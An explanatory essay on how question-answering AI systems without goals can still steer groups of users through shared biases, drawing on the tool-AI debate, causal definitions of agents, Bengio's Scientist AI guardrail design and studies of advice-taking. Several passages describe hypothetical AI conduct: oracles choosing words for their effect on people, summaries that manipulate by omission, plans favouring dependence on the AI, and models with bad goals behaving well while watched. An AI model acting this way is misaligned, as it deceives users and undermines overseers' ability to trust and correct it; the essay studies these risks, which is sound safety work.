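# How a question-answering AI without goals can steer the people who use it

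## What a question-answering model is, and what it means to steer

A question-answering model is an AI system whose only output is an answer to a query. People take any actions that follow. Those who worry about very capable AI have long been interested in such systems, because a program that has no goals and takes no actions seems a fairly safe way to benefit from a clever machine. But its users have goals, and a great many of them may consult the same model. If its answers are biased in one direction, the people who act on them will tend to move in that direction, and the group can end up with an outcome that none of its members chose and that was not the program's goal.

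Something like this happened on a small scale near Denver in June 2019. After a crash held up traffic on Peña Boulevard, which leads to the city's airport, Google Maps offered drivers a detour. According to Connie Monsees's account in CNN's *Google Maps Mishap* (2019), the detour cut her expected trip from 43 minutes to 23. It led down a dirt road that rain had turned to mud. Some cars could not get through, and about 100 others were trapped behind them. In NPR's *Google Maps Leads About 100 Drivers Into A 'Muddy Mess' In Colorado* (2019), Monsees recalls thinking the route must be all right because so many other cars were taking it. Google replied that the road was not marked as private and that unforeseen weather can cause problems for its directions.

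Nobody wanted a hundred cars in a muddy field. The drivers wanted to get to the airport, and Google had nothing to gain from their missing it. They went the same way because the app showed each of them the same route, and the line of cars then made that route look better to whoever came next. Monsees blamed the general wish to take shortcuts rather than Google. She has a point, but drivers with the same wish would have taken a different road if the app had shown them one.

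### Tools, oracles and agents

Holden Karnofsky had already used Google Maps as his main example when he defined what he called tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post of May 2012. Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. As he described it, the program scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. One could fit a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) to any behaviour, including the program's, but no such score drives the program, so it has no reason to trick anybody.

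Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two-step programs that differ only in the second step. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then tells the user what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software. Watson, the computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score beside each instead. The tool does a full search for the best action and can be extremely good at finding ways to get things done, but it leaves other people to carry them out.

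The idea goes back to a conversation and some emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute's work (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky described a two-line program in which the first line predicts what would follow from a hypothetical action and the second prints the prediction. He added that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the car to it. The drivers near Denver followed the directions themselves, and so did by hand what an agent would do as its second step.

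Tallinn doubted that one could clearly define a class of AI systems without goals. He suggested that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and that almost every AI system contains some sub-function that maximizes something. This is a reasonable worry about the word "goal", but a goal of being right is unusual because it concerns whether an answer matches a fact. It becomes a goal about the world only where the answer can change the fact.

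"Oracle" is an older term than "tool" and covers more. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition limits what the system can do but not how it works inside. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says an oracle could therefore be a tool with nothing agent-like about it, or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. It also counts a pocket calculator as a superintelligent oracle for a very narrow range of questions. Karnofsky complained that the writing he had seen on oracles assumed an agent locked in a box, whereas a tool has no motivation to contain. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to him later that year.

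Karnofsky's contrast combines two properties that don't always occur together, whether a system executes anything and whether it picks its output for the effect it will have. A courtier may only talk, yet choose every word for what the king will do next. The second property matters more for how answers influence people, so "agent" here means a system that picks its outputs for the outcomes they cause, and that would pick others if people reacted differently.

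### Steering and control

Suppose 400 shop owners each ask the same model how many units of a product to order for next month. Every shop sold 100 units last month and will sell 100 next month. Because of a quirk in its training data, the model answers 110 each time.

Each owner is a human optimizer, a person who looks for the option that best serves a goal, in this case profit. The surplus of ten is a shared bias, meaning a systematic error or preference in a model's answers that reaches all its users. If every owner orders what the model recommends, the wholesaler ships 44,000 units, customers buy 40,000, and 4,000 stay in storerooms. Real owners would probably move only a fraction of the way from their own estimate to the model's (psychologists call this fraction the weight on advice), which would leave a smaller surplus.

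The model in this example steers the owners. Steering means moving a group's outcome in a consistent direction, so that different answers would have produced a different outcome. If the model had answered 90, the owners would have ordered 36,000 units and run short. A model can steer people without intending to. But a model that gave each owner a random number scattered evenly around 100 would change individual orders and hardly move the total, so it would not steer them.

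Control is steering in which the system also adjusts its answers to keep the outcome on a target. While people follow the answers' recommendations, we often can't tell control from mere steering by looking at the outcome. We can tell them apart by asking whether the answers would change to keep the outcome on target if users started doing the opposite of what they were told.

Suppose the owners come to distrust the model and order as far below 100 as its answer is above it. An answer of 110 now leads each owner to order 90, and the total falls to 36,000. If the model does not change, it keeps answering 110, and the surplus becomes a shortage. Now suppose the model is replaced by an adviser who is paid by the wholesaler and wants 44,000 units sold. Once the adviser notices what the owners are doing, the adviser recommends 90, the owners order 110 each, and the wholesaler ships 44,000 units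 as before. The model steered the owners, but the adviser was in control throughout, even though both gave the same answer and got the same result while the owners followed the advice.

The model behaves like a misprinted map. If the map shows a bridge where there is none, walkers who follow it will keep arriving at the same riverbank, and the misprint would stay the same even if walkers began avoiding every bridge on the map. A navigation app looks more like the adviser because it offers a new route when a driver misses a turn, but it responds only to the car's current position. If a driver always turns left when told to turn right, an ordinary app will keep giving the correct turn instead of switching to the wrong one to get the car home.

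A thermostat is harder to classify. If someone opens a window, it runs the heater for longer, adjusting its output to hold a target temperature. But if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps turning it on as the room gets colder. It fails the test of reversal, so it controls the temperature only under the conditions its designers had in mind.

### The causal definition of an agent

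The rewired heater comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Discovering Agents*, gives a formal version of much the same test. It proposes that an agent is something that would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximize profit would set other prices if its customers cared more or less about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

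Their simplest example is a mouse in a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now make the ice so bad that p = 0.25. The two chances change places, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the ice will switch to the left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right will go on turning right and mostly miss the cheese. If one reads p as the chance that people do what an answer recommends, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.25 is the same experiment as the one with the contrary shop owners. The condition about learning matters: Kenton and colleagues look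 at how a system responds to changes it can find out about, since even a very determined agent cannot adapt to a change that nobody has let it discover.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and reward, and its policy is usually frozen when training stops. A frozen policy will not adapt to a new world, so Kenton and colleagues generally don't count it as an agent. They do count the training process, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. Likewise, they count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the heater. In the shop example, a frozen model that answers 110 is not an agent. But if the company behind it retrained it every month and kept whichever version sold the most stock, the company and the model together would count as an agent, even though each answer still came from a frozen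 model.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these situations one is in. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed safety measure for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. These systems may nudge users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views click more predictably. The proposal is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. Whether this works depends on where the user model came from. If the designers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to content changes the predictions, which changes the recommendations, so the system is still adapting to its own influence on people. If the user model came from some other source, that link may be missing.

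Kenton and colleagues also admit that the verdict depends on which variables one includes. If an important one is missing, the method may label a different variable as the decision or the goal. So we can't say whether there is an agent until we have drawn a boundary around the system. If the boundary includes only the model, the shop example contains no agent. Each owner is an agent, though, and would soon stop asking the model if it were clear that its advice kept filling the storeroom.

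They call a decision's effect on something the system would not adapt to "incidental influence", in contrast to "directed influence". "Incidental" is a fair word for how the influence comes about, but the influence can still be large, as it is when a rock stops water.

### Why chatbots only come close

Today's chatbots are imperfect examples of a question-answering model without goals, partly because many of them now do more than answer questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool". But it also describes how the assistant can call other programs, and warns that some calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, may be difficult or impossible to reverse. OpenAI also lists misaligned goals among the risks, meaning that the assistant might pursue the wrong objective. That would be a strange worry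 about a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since he thought it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything.

The way developers train chatbots raises a further doubt. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes two phases. In the first, a large language model learns to predict how a text continues, and to do this well it has to simulate the people and characters who appear in texts, including what they want. In the second, the developers reinforce the responses they prefer. According to the paper, this second phase refines one character, the Assistant, with its own personality, preferences and goals, and users mostly deal with this character. The paper leaves open whether there is any agency besides the character's. The network might play the Assistant for reasons of its own, or it might be more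 like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. If the paper is right about the character, the shared bias in a chatbot's answers can include the Assistant's preferences as well as mistakes of fact.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* states the company's commitment to optimizing responses for the benefit of users, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. Even a company that fulfills this intention is selecting answers partly for what they do for the reader, whereas the errors in a misprinted map are not selected for their effect on anyone.

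This limits what we can learn from cases. When people follow a chatbot into a shared mistake, that is good evidence that answers can steer a group. It is much weaker evidence about systems without goals, because the Assistant's preferences or the developers' choice of what to reinforce may have helped produce the answer. The Denver detour is a minor, everyday case, but those influences are less likely to explain it.

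Researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed language models are, but their results do not settle the matter. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. It estimates each model's abilities from subtasks, then compares this estimate with the model's performance on a larger task that requires those abilities together. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. But the experimenters assigned these goals, and a model could use less than its full abilities on an assigned task and still have leanings of its own. The models of early 2025 are also several generations old.

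Watching behaviour may not be enough either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a model that lacks the ability to do a task may look the same as one that isn't pursuing the goal, and that a system with bad goals could behave well when doing so served them. The test of reversal has the same weakness. An adviser who suspected that the shop owners were only pretending to do the opposite could keep recommending 110 until they stopped pretending. Because behaviour can mislead, the study also uses probes (small programs that try to read information off a network's internal activity) to check whether information about the goal is present before and after the model reasons.

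## Whether a system that only answers can direct events

Most of the debate about tool AI has been about whether it would be safe if it were far more intelligent than people. The arguments are still relevant to ordinary question-answering models because they concern how people get from an answer to an action, which is much the same whether the answer comes from a route planner or a superintelligence.

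### Yudkowsky's planning oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He was partly defending his institute's work, and he argued that building a safe "planning Oracle", as he called a tool AI, would take much the same skills as building a safe agent. But his reasons also add up to an argument about steering:

1. There are too many possible plans for a program to examine them all, so a planning oracle has to search by shortcuts and rank what it finds.
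2. The plan that comes out on top therefore depends on the shortcuts as well as on the user's goal.
3. People often can't check a plan that is better than anything they could have devised, so they carry it out on trust.
4. So features of the program that nobody chose as a goal can decide what people do.

The claim about shortcuts is hard to deny. In his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that not even Google Maps checks every route. He would start with A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising routes first. If that were too slow, he would try weighted A*, which is faster but guarantees only that the route's travel time is within a known factor of the best. Suppose the factor is 1.2 and the best route takes 50 minutes. The program may return any route of up to 60 minutes, and which one it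 returns depends on details of the algorithm. If it returns a slower route, every driver who asks the same question gets that same route. This shared bias can arise even when the program's travel times are exact for every route it examines.

For route planning, we can at least put a limit on how much worse the program's route is than the best one. But Yudkowsky thought no program would come close to the best answer to open-ended questions of the form "how do I do X?", and that the answers people got would depend heavily on which ones the program could easily generate.

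People have to take some plans on trust, but they can check others. Yudkowsky's examples of the first kind are a chess computer's pawn move, chosen by searching a tree of billions of possible continuations, and a DNA sequence that is supposed to produce a cancer-curing protein, when no human can verify how the protein will fold. Programs can now predict the folding of many proteins, but a chemist who relies on one is still trusting a program's answer. Doctors, however, can test a drug on a few patients before giving it to everybody, and a driver soon finds out whether a road is open. People have to rely on trust mainly when the result comes late or appears only after a great many people have acted.

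One could ask for plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky replied that other things would then go wrong, and borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that death is near and certain, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The example assumes that the program scores each answer by what happens after the patient hears it. If the program instead scored the treatments themselves and reported the best one, nothing in its scoring would favor that reply. So the oracle is already an agent in the sense used here, because it picks its words for their effect. Yudkowsky's point was that a programmer could easily write such an agent while believing it to be a tool.

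### Karnofsky's fixed display

Karnofsky replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's post, using the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an extremely powerful agent. If someone had a workable approximation of AIXI, Karnofsky would have it compute the best policy. A fixed algorithm that does not try to maximize anything would then print the policy in readable form, and a second would answer questions about the policy's effects. The program would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would read the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means.

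Yudkowsky objected that AIXI was a poor choice, since it can only pursue goals about its own sensory data and nobody can tell what its internal models represent. He also objected more generally to printing out an action's consequences, because any action has a huge number of them and a display has to leave out nearly all. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the program has no information that people value music, it may not list the loss.

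Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't think the way he does either, and that he couldn't understand a dump of its calculations but can understand its suggestion from the map on the screen. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to see why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for finding out, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had looked into it.

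I think the fixed display in Karnofsky's design addresses the worry about control, because a rule that prints the same description whatever the reader will do with it isn't choosing words to manipulate the reader. But the design doesn't reduce steering. If the rule leaves out music collections, it leaves them out for everybody who asks, and a lot of music will burn.

### What a summary leaves out

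Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* argues that a tool AI could steer people through its summaries of plans. Asked to prevent human suffering, he suggests, the AI might list two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases, and people would pick the cure. But a real plan would look more like a long series of instructions to fund this laboratory and email that politician, and nobody could tell from the instructions where they led. People would have to judge the plan by its summary, so the rule for what makes a good summary would do the job that a goal does in an agent.

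Armstrong considered some rules for what makes a summary good. If a good summary is one that people in the future will agree was good, the top plan might be one that alters those people. If a good summary has to cover a list of important things, anything missing from the list can disappear without anybody noticing. People also can't ask the tool for several summaries and choose the best, because they don't know what is being summarized. They could test the tool on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong thought was better than nothing.

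The same thing can happen with more ordinary advice. Suppose the 400 shop owners ask their model to compare suppliers, and it lists each supplier's price and delivery time but not whether the shop can return unsold goods. The facts are all correct and the owners choose freely. Most of them pick the cheapest supplier, which doesn't accept returns, and when sales fall they are left with goods they can't send back. The result would have been different if the model had also listed return policies.

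Armstrong also made the stronger claim that the tool will favour plans that people never want to stop, because a plan stopped halfway achieves nothing. In effect, we would be asking it for plans that seduce us. A reader objected in the comments that a tool only reports which plans would give a high value of the parameter P, and does not try to produce output that maximizes P.

Much of the dispute comes down to whether a program ranks plans by what they would do if carried out or by what will happen once it recommends them. Suppose a town asks how to reduce traffic deaths. Plan A would save 100 lives a year, but there is only a 10% chance that the council will adopt it if the program recommends it. Plan B would save 40, with a 90% chance. The first kind of program recommends A. The second multiplies the lives saved by the chance of adoption, gets 10 for A and 36 for B, and recommends B. The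 second could also get a higher score by describing A more attractively. If better wording raised the chance of adoption to 50%, A would score 50 and the program would recommend it instead.

Both programs only print text, and both fit the description "calculate which action would maximize P". But the program that takes the council's reaction into account would change its answer if the council would react differently, which makes it an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The user can't see this difference on the screen. Ignoring people's reactions can also produce bad advice, such as an evacuation plan that assumes everyone will leave at once. Designers who want useful advice therefore have a reason to make the program account for those reactions, which makes it an agent.

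Armstrong argues that most plans go better with a clever adviser on hand, so an honest ranking will tend to favour plans that bring people back to the AI for more advice, even if the AI has no preference for being used. He concluded that a tool AI would be only slightly safer than a free agent. That seems about right if the tool's ranking takes into account how people will react to the list, but too harsh if it doesn't.

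### Gwern on users who stop checking

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users will come to prefer agents even to well-designed tools, because they want results and advice is only a means to them. Having a person approve each step also slows things down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading program, no improvement to the rest of the program can make it more than twice as fast, so a firm that removes the overseer will beat one that doesn't.

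Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, shows how the choice of moves can shift from people to the programs that advise them. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

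Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run learns faster. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should never do worse than a tool, though Gwern grants that this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. Some chatbots can now send emails and delete files, which suggests Gwern was right that AI would move from tools toward agents, though law and the fear of rare disasters may slow this change in some fields.

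The period before people let a system act for itself is more relevant to what answers alone can do. Gwern observes that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check before doing what it recommends. A player who makes every move a game program suggests has not given the program a goal, but the program's errors reach the board uncorrected.

Gwern applies this to the navigation apps Google Maps and Waze, and calls the drivers "appendages" of the tool. The word is harsh, but the point is sound. The apps give directions for people to follow, and when enough people do, the traffic changes. It may get worse even if every driver is given their own fastest route, because drivers who each take the route that is best for them can slow one another down. So answers can harm a group even when they contain no error about any one user's trip.

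### Is an oracle an agent if people obey it?

The argument resumed in 2025, when Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and colleagues including Cohen proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would build theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing any goal. To show what they meant by a goal, Bengio and his colleagues contrasted a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only sorts things into categories.

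Raymond D, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thought this distinction was too sharp. The commenter argued that if someone trained a classifier to label chess moves by quality, anyone who played the top-rated move would have a chess program, and the only change would be that we call the outputs moves instead of classifications.

We can't recognize an agent from the form of its output, but we can look at what happens when the user changes. Suppose a classifier rates each chess move by the chance of winning if both sides play well afterwards. A player who always picks the top-rated move wins a lot of games. If the player starts picking the lowest-rated move instead, the classifier still rates good moves highly, and the player loses. An agent trying to make this player win would start giving good moves low ratings. The classifier isn't trying to make anyone win, even though it forms a strong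 chess player when combined with someone who follows its ratings.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion took the critics to be defending a kind of "no free lunch theorem", in which either you don't act on an oracle's answers at all or the oracle is as much an agent as any other system. The reasoning would be that an oracle is like an agent because its outputs also change the world once people follow them. The participant thought this clearly false. A powerful agent is worrying because it aims at a particular outcome and will change its outputs to get there if you try to stop it. An oracle's answers depend on a criterion such as truth, not on what you do with them. The participant set aside self-fulfilling answers, which need separate treatment.

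The reply successfully rebuts the claim that the oracle is an agent, but it does not show, and was not meant to show, that the oracle has no influence. An oracle without goals can still steer the people who follow it if its answers lean one way. If those answers stay the same however people respond, the oracle steers people without controlling them.

This makes the influence easier to correct than an agent's would be. Once the shop owners learn that the model's answer is always ten too high, they can subtract ten, and the model will not raise its answer to 120 to make up for it. But it also means that the model will not notice the unsold stock and change its advice, as an adviser who wanted the owners to do well would.

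Control can still arise when people act on the answers. A participant in the same discussion imagined asking an oracle what code to put into a robot, then running it. The oracle may have no goal, but the robot's program can respond to obstacles, so the answer contains an agent. A written plan can do the same if it includes instructions for what to do when people resist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes another way, in which a user asks the system how to achieve a goal, acts on the answer, reports what happened and asks again. The answers then change as the outcome drifts from the target, but the user sets that target, and the user and the system exercise control together.

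Some of the disagreement was about degree. Raymond D's critics and supporters both accepted that systems fall on a spectrum, from those trained on a company's share price over several years to those trained only on whether each output is correct. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the nonprofit that now develops the design, likewise says that agency depends on what a system can do, how goal-directed it is and how intelligent it is, all of which vary by degree.

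Raymond D's comment raises another objection, which does not depend on where one draws the line. Several models of the world might fit the data equally well, and each might give its own consistent set of answers. A superintelligent system could pick among them without our noticing. Raymond D was worried about a system that used this freedom, but a system that merely tended to settle such ties in one direction would also steer the people who asked.

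### How Scientist AI works

The 2026 version of Scientist AI is the most detailed attempt to build an oracle without goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets it out as a list of requirements and proofs. Scientist AI is still a design, and the paper specifies what the data processing must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

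The Predictor learns from records that separate facts from claims. The records list measurements and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as claims somebody made, with the source and date. The data can therefore include the Flat Earth Society's view that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards without marking it as true. The aim is for the Predictor to explain why people write what they write, instead of learning to write like them and picking up their goals in the process.

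Training pushes the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities one should hold after taking the evidence into account. One begins with a prior, P_0, which gives a probability to every possible account of how the world works and favours simpler accounts. One then updates on the dataset D_n, which contains n records, so that accounts that explain the records well gain probability and the others lose it. The result is

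P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

the probability of statement y given context x and everything in the data. No computer can work this out exactly, so the Predictor, Q, approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if the prior, the data and the range of models considered determine it, with no regard to what the answer will bring about. An honest answer in this sense can be wrong.

They also require consequence-invariant training. Nothing in the training may reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or are likely to cause, once people use them. This rules out training on users' approval, and also the subtler practice of keeping whichever version turned out best after release. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. It just gets no reward for bringing any of them about. (Developers may add what happened after release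 to the data for a later Predictor, which raises questions of its own.)

A toy example shows what consequence invariance is meant to prevent. A marker moves left or right along a number line, and the Predictor's published forecast affects the odds of each step. The setup is otherwise symmetric between left and right. Forecasts that pulled the marker towards +5 from both sides would push it right at both +3 and −3. But a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat mirror images alike, so if it pushes right at +3, it must push left at −3. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5. It could still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues say.

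This is a mathematical version of the difference between steering and control, but the requirement applies to the training rather than to the trained Predictor, which may still break the symmetry by making lopsided errors. For example, training that favors neither left nor right can accidentally produce a Predictor biased toward the right.

### What the theorem bounds

The main safety theorem concerns such accidents. Designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the risk of that event, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so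 it withholds the prediction. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, a September 2026 paper, uses the Predictor in a similar supervisory role inside a larger system, where it forecasts the consequences of actions that an AI agent proposes.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the risk of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering anything. The theorem states that, at every stage of training,

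probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose all the Predictors that random settings might produce before training are sorted into narrow bands by their loss, a score for how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a million.

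The proof takes only a few lines, and its importance depends on whether R_shell and C_bad are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards such errors. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number in practice, and that experiments could show that R_shell is large but could not certify that it is small.

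Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how few Predictors would make all the errors needed for serious harm. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversations, and that 1% of Predictors make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

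Errors that come from a shared bias are far from independent. If a single flaw makes the Predictor underrate the danger of a certain kind of reply, the Predictor may make the same error in all 10,000 places. The fraction of Predictors that make every error is then the fraction that have the flaw, which could be 1%.

### Whether a shared honest mistake is covered

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute", or harm from people who misuse an honest Predictor. It also does not cover cases where somebody engineers the prior or the dataset so that the posterior itself steers people towards harm. They leave open what happens when several Predictors interact.

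The meaning of "uncoordinated" is unclear for a mistake that reaches everyone. The shop model's answer of 110 coordinated the shop owners without anyone planning it. Whether the theorem covers a mistake like this depends on where the mistake comes from.

Suppose the records contain too many sales from December, when people buy more, and nothing that would reveal the problem. The correct posterior estimate from those records is then about 110. A perfectly trained Predictor will answer 110 to all 400 owners, and its loss will be zero. The theorem does not protect against this error, because it uses the posterior to determine what is dangerous, and the posterior contains the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards as a separate question. They exclude this case either way, as engineered data if the wholesaler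 picked the December records on purpose, or as an honest mistake from limited data if the records got there by accident.

Now suppose the records are fine and the posterior is 100, but imperfect training has left the Predictor answering 110. The error is then a departure from the posterior. If it were serious enough to cause H, and the guardrail missed it, the Predictor would count as dangerous even without a hidden goal. So the theorem does cover some shared mistakes, but it helps only if Predictors with such flaws are rare. The argument that they are rare works best for harms that need many separate errors, because a single repeated flaw is much more likely to arise.

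A surplus of 4,000 units is not the kind of harm the theorem is about. A more troubling gap is that the guardrail checks only one answer at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that many individually acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect. They therefore have to assume that even the ideal posterior, behind its guardrail, keeps the total risk within the limit, and they say that designers must check or assume this for each deployment. They mention one remedy, which is to divide a total risk allowance among the answers. Designers would then need to know how the effects of separate answers combine, which depends on how far people follow the answers.

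## How much weight people give to a model's answer

A biased answer moves people only as far as they follow it, and psychologists have a standard way to measure how far that is. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) first makes an estimate alone, then sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight on advice is the fraction of the gap that the judge closes:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

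Suppose a shop owner expects to sell 90 units, the model answers 110, and the owner orders 98. The owner has moved 8 of the 20 units between the first estimate and the model's answer, so w = 8/20 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the owner ignored the answer, and a weight of 1 means the owner adopted it. An owner who distrusts the model might move away from its answer and order 85, which gives a weight of −0.25. If the model's answer matches the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the difference between them is zero.

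In the earlier example, 400 owners would each have ordered the correct 100 units without the model. If they give the model's answer a weight of 0.4, each orders 104, and the total surplus is 1,600 units instead of 4,000.

This habit of moving only part of the way dampens a fixed error, but it gives much less protection against an adviser with a target, who can exaggerate. To get an owner whose first estimate is 100 to order 110, the adviser only has to recommend 125. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out the general case. Their advisor wants a person's decision to land on a target r, and the person combines the recommendation with a prior guess μ_0 according to how precise each one seems. If the person consults nobody else, the best recommendation is

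S_A = r + (r − μ_0) / r_A,

where r_A is the person's trust in the advisor relative to trust in the prior guess. A weight of 0.4 corresponds to r_A = 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, and the formula gives 110 + 15 = 125. A model without goals makes no such correction, so its error reaches the decision at a discount.

### Advice from people and from algorithms

Early studies used human advisors. According to the summary in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. That is often too little, because if two people are equally well informed and make independent errors, each would do best to go halfway. Psychologists call the shortfall egocentric discounting.

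Studies that replaced the human advisor with a computer seemed to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a tendency that became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment, and called this algorithm appreciation. Both findings can be true if people start out trusting a program and lose that trust when they see it fail.

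People can still underuse artificial advisors. Joshua Zonca and colleagues had 89 participants work with seven artificial advisors and found that the participants used good advice less than they should have, according to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*.

### Weights for AI advice

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 people played city managers as part of a university course. In each round, a participant forecast a quantity, such as the number of applications to a municipal grant program, saw a recommendation and then forecast again. A label attributed the recommendation to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Liu and Sinchaisri had fixed all the numbers beforehand, so they were measuring reactions to the labels rather than to anything an AI system had written.

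The single weight that best fitted all the rounds with a given source was 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. Averaging each participant's average weight instead gave the human expert the highest weight, at 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.38 for the city's AI.

The two methods disagree partly because the first gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's own forecast. Suppose someone moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away and ignores advice that is 10 units away. The weights for the two rounds are 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4, but the single weight that best fits both rounds is about 0.79. The gap between the two methods' results suggests that participants gave more weight to advice that differed a lot from their own view. If so, we could not rely on people to discount the biggest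 errors most, although two rounds per source is limited evidence.

The margins of error were wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the city's AI), and all participants saw the sources in the same order, with a different task for each source. It seems fair to conclude that participants moved roughly two-fifths to two-thirds of the way toward the advice, and that we can't tell from this experiment whether they trusted AI more than people.

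In other rounds, participants saw recommendations from both AI systems, and the best fit gave a weight of 0.35 to the participant's own forecast, 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. If both systems had the same bias, that bias would have a combined weight of 0.65, so a second AI's opinion helps only if the two make different mistakes.

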